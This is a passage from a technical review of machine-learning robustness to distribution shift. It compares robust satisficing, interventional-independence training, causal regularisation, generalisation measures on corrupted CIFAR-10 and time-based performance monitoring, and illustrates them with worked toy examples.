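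L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and C(r) is the added loss from caution, which grows with r. If the shifted distribution lies at distance d from the training data, the uncovered distance is d − r, or zero once r reaches d. Increasing r reduces the first term and raises the second until r reaches d, after which it only raises the second. For ordinary training the first term is L · d, and the researchers give an example showing that this linear growth with d cannot be improved.

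They compare this with robust satisficing, in which the user sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius. Training then minimizes k, the multiple of the distance by which the loss may exceed that level. The first term of the bound becomes k · d, where k is smaller than L. The radius method subtracts a fixed amount r from the distance, while robust satisficing reduces the slope from L to k. With L = 1, r = 1 and k = 0.5, the shift terms are 0.5 for the radius method and 0.75 for robust satisficing at d = 1.5, but 2 and 1.5 at d = 3. If caution adds a similar amount of loss under both methods, the radius is better when the shift is about as large as planned, and the lower slope is better when the shift is much larger.

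Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion for cases with partial knowledge. Distributionally robust training does better when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. Robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the size has been badly underestimated. In their stock-planning simulation, demand rises after training and the planner has to guess by how much. Robust satisficing led to lower total costs when early orders were cheap and the guess was far too low. This advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and it reversed when the guess was too high. Because the simulation varies the error in the guess, it comes closer to a sweep than most trials of robust training do. The bounds are upper limits on the error, and a smaller upper limit does not guarantee a smaller error.

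### A smaller gap at the expense of unshifted accuracy

*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) studies classifiers that see a few examples of the shift during training. In its artificial dataset, two binary properties, P and Q, determine the position of a point in a plane. Normally Q is a copy of P. Under intervention, the experimenter sets Q at random, so it no longer predicts P. The position always contains enough information to recover P, but the boundary for Q is simpler, so a network can take the shortcut of predicting P from Q.

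The intervention produced 400 of the 40,000 training points. The researchers compared ordinary training with a version that gives the two kinds of data equal weight.

| Training | Accuracy for P without shift | Accuracy for P under intervention | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.97% | 58.56% | 41.41 |
| Equal weight | 93.24% | 68.65% | 24.59 |

Always guessing P's more common value would be right 60% of the time, and the ordinary network did no better than that under intervention. Equal weighting shrank the gap by 16.8 points, but only 10.1 of those points came from better answers under intervention. The other 6.7 came from worse answers without it, so someone who looked only at the gap would overstate the improvement. The predictor with the smallest gap also may not have the lowest error under shift, as seen with predictor A.

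The experiment measured accuracy only at the two endpoints, but for this kind of shift they determine the whole curve. Let t be the share of examples in which Q is random. The data at intensity t are a mixture of two fixed distributions, so the accuracy of any fixed model varies linearly with t between its endpoint values. The two lines cross at t = 0.40, so equal weighting is the better choice only if more than 40% of future examples come from the intervention. The tested shift was the same kind that appeared in training, and the experiment did not test other kinds, such as a change in how P affects a point's position.

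Sreekumar and Boddeti also measured how strongly the network's internal features for P and Q depended on each other under intervention, on a scale where 0 means independence. The value was 0.79 after ordinary training and 0.54 after equal weighting. This led them to RepLIn, a method that penalises the dependence directly. They report that it also improves robustness over ordinary training for face images and toxic comments. For linear models, they prove that enforcing independence lowers the error under intervention if a large enough share of the training data comes from interventions. The penalty has little data to act on when there are only a handful of such examples.

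### Comparing two training environments

Analysts often have data from two sets of conditions, or environments, but no measurement of what changed between them. Anchor regression can use the environment label as its anchor, but it then responds only to a difference in average residuals. In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) also compare the variances and covariances.

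Suppose the thermometers do not drift in one environment, while in the other half of them drift by 1.41 and half by −1.41. The average residual is zero in both, so anchor regression with an environment label has nothing to penalise and returns b = 1/3, the pooled least-squares weight. Causal regularisation detects that the readings are more variable in the second environment and minimises

(1 − b)² + b² + (1 + γ)b².

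The weight is now 1/(3 + γ). (In this method γ = 0 stands for pooled least squares, so its values of γ are 1 lower than those of anchor regression for the same predictor.)

In general, the loss is the average risk in the two environments plus γ/2 times a penalty derived from the difference between the two risks. That difference can be negative for some weights, so the method flips the sign of any negative curvature to keep the penalty from falling below zero. The loss again equals a worst-case risk, over all distributions whose variances and covariances stay within a limit that grows with γ. The proof requires only that the variances be finite. The relationships between variables need not be linear or even causal, although the predictor is still a weighted sum.

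Because the method makes weaker assumptions, it recovers the causal weights only under extra conditions, including that the average outcome for given values of its causes is the same in every environment. In one simulation, the second environment also changed the outcome directly. The true causal weights were 1 and 0, but the method's weights approached 0.44 and −0.92 as γ increased. These weights protect against larger changes of the same kind, as V-REx does in the buildings with erratic heat loss.

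Berarducci and colleagues tested the method on human retinal cells in which experimenters had altered single genes. They predicted the activity of one gene from that of nine others. One training environment contained 11,485 cells without a targeted change, and the other contained 1,120 cells in which one of four predictor genes had been altered. The test covered 417 other alterations.

| Training data | Selected γ | Test environments where least squares had the lower error |
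|---|---|---|
| All cells | 1.93 | 75.3% |
| 100 cells per environment | 0.28 | 22.8% |

With all the data, the penalty made predictions slightly worse in most cases where it hurt, which was three out of four environments, and improved them by a larger amount in a minority. With little data, it usually helped. The researchers explain that least squares is already precise in large samples, whereas in small ones the comparison between environments adds useful information. The benefit may therefore have more to do with sampling error than with the shift. Ridge regression on the same 100 cells per environment would be a useful comparison, because it also reduces sampling error but does not use information about the environments.

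The rule for choosing γ may also have contributed to the poor result with all cells. It picks the value with the smallest penalty term on held-out data, regardless of the average error. For the thermometer, that term is proportional to b², so with unlimited data the rule would always select the largest γ available, even if the average error rose. In two of the simulations, it did select the largest value tried. Rothenhäusler and colleagues' cross-validation compares values of γ by their prediction error, so it can select a smaller γ when further flattening would not reduce that error.

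By the researchers' approximate classification, 219 of the 417 tested environments also lay beyond the guarantee. Of the rest, 121 fell within the range that pooled least squares already covers, and 77 fell within the additional range that the penalty covers at γ = 1.93. The alterations have no natural order, so the trial gives 417 separate comparisons rather than a risk curve. Plotting the difference in error against each environment's distance from the protected range would come closer to a curve, and would show whether the penalty reduces error at the intensities where it should according to the theory.

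## Evidence from natural shifts

A controlled sweep is useful in practice only if models that withstand the chosen shift also withstand the changes they meet after deployment, and those changes rarely come one at a time. Suppose the thermometers drift by t in the same winter in which visitors warm every room by s. B's residual becomes (e − u + s − t)/2, and its risk is

0.5 + (s − t)²/4.

A drift of 2 alone raises B's risk from 0.5 to 1.5, and so do visitors who warm the rooms by 2. When both happen together, the errors cancel and the risk stays at 0.5, although the readings move by 4. Adding the two separately measured effects would give a predicted risk of 2.5. If the rooms cool by 2 while the thermometers drift, the risk is 4.5. A tester would have to vary both changes together to predict these results.

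Natural shifts also have no agreed unit of intensity, and sometimes no unit could rank them for every model. For example, thermometers might drift by 2 in one building, while visitors warm the rooms by 1.5 in another. The visitors are worse for model A, whose risk is 3.25 with them and 1 with the drift, but the drift is worse for model B, whose risk is 1.5 with the drift and 1.06 with the visitors. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, found the same difficulty in random feature models, which are networks that keep random weights in the first layer and fit only the last. They call a shift harder if it moves variation in the inputs towards directions that varied little in training. When label noise is small, a harder shift always gives these models a larger error. But the definition leaves many pairs of shifts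 unranked, and for one such pair, which shift caused the larger error depended on the size of the model.

### Accuracy with and without shift

Much of the doubt about synthetic tests goes back to work from 2019 to 2021. Several teams built new test sets for well-known benchmarks by repeating the original data collection as closely as they could. According to *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2024), accuracy dropped significantly on the new images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the models' errors on the old and new sets were strongly linearly correlated. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues reported similarly strong correlations for a variety of natural shifts. On CIFAR-10.1, a new test set for CIFAR-10, accuracy tends to rise by 1.7 percentage points for each point gained on the original test set.

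Rohan Taori and colleagues found in 2020 that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural image shifts. Tripuraneni and colleagues similarly concluded from the literature of the time that standard methods for improving robustness gave little protection against natural shifts, and that ordinary training often did better. These findings describe the image models of that period, and models trained on much larger and more varied data may behave differently.

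If all models lay exactly on one line, unshifted accuracy would determine shifted accuracy, and a sensitivity measure would not improve the prediction for that shift. It could still help predict the line for a new shift. For real models, it could also explain why some lie above or below the line.

The line also affects how to judge a penalty on sensitivity. With a slope of 1.7, a penalty that lowers unshifted accuracy by one point must lift the model 1.7 points above the line to keep accuracy on the new test set from falling. The performance gap shrinks by 0.7 points for each point gained in unshifted accuracy, so a measure can correlate with the gap merely because it tracks accuracy. A fair test therefore compares models that are equally accurate without shift.

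Such a measure can still be useful when the correlation is strong. Suppose the models' unshifted accuracies are spread evenly over 60 points, and their shifted accuracies scatter around a line of slope 1 with a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation is 0.99 across all the models, but only 0.59 among models within a 5-point range. Someone choosing between several good models is usually comparing models within a narrow range like this.

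### When such a relation can be proved

Ordinary linear regression shows where a line can come from. Let a model have n inputs and m training examples, and let σ² be the variance of the noise in the training outcomes. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that its expected excess risk on shifted data is

σ² · n/(m − n − 1) · average of (test variance / training variance),

where the average runs over the separate directions in which the training inputs vary. Without shift the average is 1. The excess risk with shift is therefore a fixed multiple of the excess risk without it, whatever the number of training examples.

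Suppose half the directions have a variance of 2 in training and the other half have a variance of 0.5. If these variances swap, the ratios are 0.25 and 4, and the multiple is 2.125. If the variances instead become 2.4 and 0.1, the multiple is 0.7, so the shift makes the task easier. The large errors come from directions that varied too little in training for the model to learn their weights well.

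For random feature models the relation is again a straight line, but with a constant added. Its slope is at least 1 for harder shifts and at most 1 for easier ones. The proof requires more random features than training examples, and with fewer features the relation is clearly curved. Real ImageNet classifiers fit this pattern, with slopes of 1.37 on a greyscale version of a newer test set and 0.95 on a version limited to pictures whose labels annotators largely agreed on.

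LeJeune and colleagues vary the strength of the ridge penalty instead of the amount of data. In their simplest case, the penalty shrinks every weight to a fraction α of its true value. The risk on each distribution is then

(1 − α)² · (variance that the inputs explain) + noise variance.

Both risks are linear in (1 − α)², so they are linear in each other. This argument requires the training inputs to vary in every direction that matters for the outcome, but other conditions can also produce a linear relationship.

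The result extends to very large linear models with a ridge penalty. Their error rate under shift always rises with their error rate without shift as the amount of data, the penalty weight or the training loss varies. The relation can fail for the logistic loss, which many developers use to compare classifiers, so a model with a lower validation loss may have a higher loss after the shift. It can also fail when training penalises the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares.

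The theory assumes that the models share the same features. When the researchers trained several deep networks to distinguish even digits from odd ones and tested them on a harder set of handwriting, the networks followed different curves. Accuracy on unshifted data is therefore a safer guide for choosing the training settings of one network than for choosing between networks.

Both sets of proofs also assume covariate shift, so they don't cover the drifting thermometer. The best guess of the room's temperature given the two inputs is (X1 + X2 − t)/2, so drift changes the relation between inputs and outcome. Choosing by unshifted risk would therefore favour B over the penalised predictors, although B does worse than they do at a drift of 3. Residual sensitivity correctly predicts that B will do worse.

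### Forty measures of a trained network

In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested whether properties of a trained network predict how much accuracy it loses on altered images. They trained three designs of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of learning rate, batch size, weight decay and other settings. For each network, they computed 40 measures from the original data alone. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, a small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, and on CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of slightly changed images.

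They scored each measure by comparing pairs of networks that differed in only one setting. The score is a Kendall correlation, the share of pairs that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. Without ties, a score of 0.2 means the measure ranks 60% of pairs correctly. The table gives average scores over the three designs for five of the measures.

| Measure | Training minus clean test accuracy | Training minus corrupted accuracy | Clean test minus corrupted accuracy |
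|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Input gradient | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Path norm | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | −0.13 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Product of layer norms | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

Sharpness is how much the training loss rises after a small step in the weights in the direction that raises the loss fastest. A network with low sharpness is in a flat region of the loss. The input gradient measures how steeply the loss changes with the input image, so it is the closest of the five to residual sensitivity. Path norm, as computed here, is the sum of the logarithms of the sizes of the layers' weights.

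How useful a measure was depended on the test data. Path norm helped somewhat to predict the drop from training pictures to new clean ones but didn't help for corrupted pictures, while the input gradient showed the opposite pattern. Sharpness had a positive score in all three columns. The product of layer norms, the loose stand-in for a network's Lipschitz constant, ranked slightly more pairs wrongly than correctly in every column.

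The scores for the performance gap, in the last column, are modest. The input gradient had the highest score of all 40 measures, at 0.15, which means it ranks only about 58% of pairs correctly. Most of that score comes from one design, Network in Network, where it was 0.38, compared with an average of 0.03 for the other two designs. The score also depended on which setting was varied, at 0.25 for weight decay and −0.08 for learning rate.

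Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to pick one network from a group, as a developer would. They scored the chosen network from 0, for the smallest drop from training to altered pictures in its group, to 1, for the largest. On CIFAR-10-C, the average score over 13 groups was 0.15 for the input gradient, 0.17 for sharpness, 0.17 for accuracy on clean held-out pictures and 0.43 for a random choice. The 95% interval for the input gradient runs from 0.07 to 0.24, so the comparison does not establish that the input gradient beats clean accuracy.

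The researchers caution that the network with the smallest drop is not always the most accurate on altered pictures. In this analysis, the two measures rank the networks in nearly the same order because the researchers kept only networks with an average training loss of at most 0.01. The loss on a wrongly classified picture is at least 0.69, so these networks can be wrong on at most 1.4% of the training pictures. However, the researchers had not fixed the limit of 0.01 in advance, and some of their other comparisons changed when they removed it.

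Separate results by severity suggest that sensitivity measures have more to add when the shift is strong.

| Selection rule | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Clean accuracy | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Random choice | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Number of groups | 5 | 10 | 4 |

Clean accuracy was as good a predictor as sharpness under mild corruption but a much worse one under strong corruption. We would expect this if risk curves start close together and then spread apart. But there are few groups, and they differ between severities. Clean accuracy scored 0.35 at severity 3 and 0.17 in the main comparison, so its result depends heavily on which networks are included. None of the five best measures at severity 1 was among the five best at severity 2.

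Nakai and colleagues state that their results are not evidence about natural shifts. A direct test would evaluate the same networks on CIFAR-10.1 and check whether the input gradient or sharpness predicts how far each network lies from the line relating accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set to accuracy on CIFAR-10.1.

### Time as the varying parameter

Time is one natural parameter whose value is known for every observation. In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify yearbook portraits of American students as male or female. They used portraits from 1930 to 1934 for training and portraits from 1936 to 2013 for testing. Accuracy stayed almost constant until 1966, then dropped sharply, and had partly recovered by 1996.

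Testing only on portraits from 1936 and 1966 would have suggested that the network was insensitive to changes over time. The recovery also shows that the calendar year is a poor unit of shift intensity. Portraits from the 1990s are further in time from the training data than those from 1980, but the network made fewer errors on them, perhaps because the relevant features had become more like those of the 1930s again.

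Labels for new data are often expensive, so the researchers tried to estimate the accuracy curve without them. Their method works in four steps:

1. It starts with labelled portraits from 1935.
2. It matches the next year's unlabelled portraits to these so that the total distance between matched pictures is as small as possible.
3. It passes the labels along the matches, and repeats the process year by year.
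4. It compares the network's predictions for each year with the labels passed down to that year.

Matching in small steps can help when a direct match between the first and last data would fail. In a controlled test, Koebler and colleagues rotated handwritten digits by 180 degrees in 20 steps. Their stepwise method's accuracy estimates were off by 10 percentage points on average, compared with 22 for direct matching and at least 48 for methods based on the network's confidence. On the yearbooks, only their method's estimate followed the drop in accuracy after 1966. It needed some new labels to follow the later recovery, possibly because many of the labels it had carried forward from earlier steps were wrong by then.

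The guarantee assumes gradual Lipschitz smoothness. From one step to the next, the inputs move by a Wasserstein distance of at most ε, and the distributions of outcomes for two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. If the loss changes by at most one unit per unit of change in the outcome, the estimate is wrong by at most the sum of L · ε over all steps.

A slow change alone does not make the estimate accurate. Suppose the thermometers drift by 2 in twenty equal steps. The method matches each reading to one 0.1 lower, carries over the right temperatures, and correctly estimates A's mean absolute error as 0.80. Now suppose the thermometers stay accurate and visitors gradually warm the rooms by 2. The heating settings and readings have the same distributions as before, so the estimate is still 0.80, but A's actual error is 2.02. Within the matched pairs, the temperature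 moves as far as the reading, so L is 1 and the guarantee allows the estimate to be off by up to 2. Without new temperature measurements, nobody could tell the two cases apart.

To check the assumption on the portraits, the researchers looked for the closest pair of pictures from consecutive years with different labels. If the distance between them is 0.2, L must be at least 1/0.2, or 5. A Lipschitz constant estimated from a sample is only a lower limit, and the check used just 100 portraits per year, so it cannot confirm that L is small.

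They also combined the estimates of L and ε into a measure of each year's shift, (1 + L)ε, which had a correlation of 0.86 with the network's performance. The correlation between the accumulated bound and the actual error of the estimate was 0.56. These correlations are weaker support for the theory than they seem. In the theory, (1 + L)ε limits the change in performance from one year to the next, not the level of performance in a given year. The researchers measured distances in the network's own features, so when the network places male and female portraits close together, the estimate of L rises and the network tends to make more mistakes. L and the error can therefore rise together without any new shift that year. Neighbouring years also resemble one another, so the correlations rest on fewer independent observations than there are years.

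An accuracy curve over time shows when performance changed, but not why. Koebler and colleagues point out that around 1980 many male students wore their hair much as female students had around 1930. That fits the timing of the change, but photography, clothing and the mix of students could also have changed in those years. The flat stretch before 1966 is ambiguous too, since changes with opposite effects may have cancelled each other out.

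Labels for hairstyle would help separate these explanations. Suppose the network is right about 95% of short-haired men and 40% of long-haired men in every year. If the share of men with long hair rises from 0 to 30%, accuracy for men falls from 95% to 78.5%, even though the network does no worse on either group. If accuracy also falls among short-haired men, something besides the share of long hair must be contributing to the drop.

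An experimenter could test the explanation more directly by gradually lengthening the hair in 1935 portraits of men and leaving everything else unchanged. If accuracy fell by about as much as it did after 1966, hairstyle would be a plausible main cause, provided that the editing itself did not cause the errors. Lengthening the hair of women who already had long hair would be a useful control, because it involves the same kind of editing but does not make the pictures resemble the other sex.
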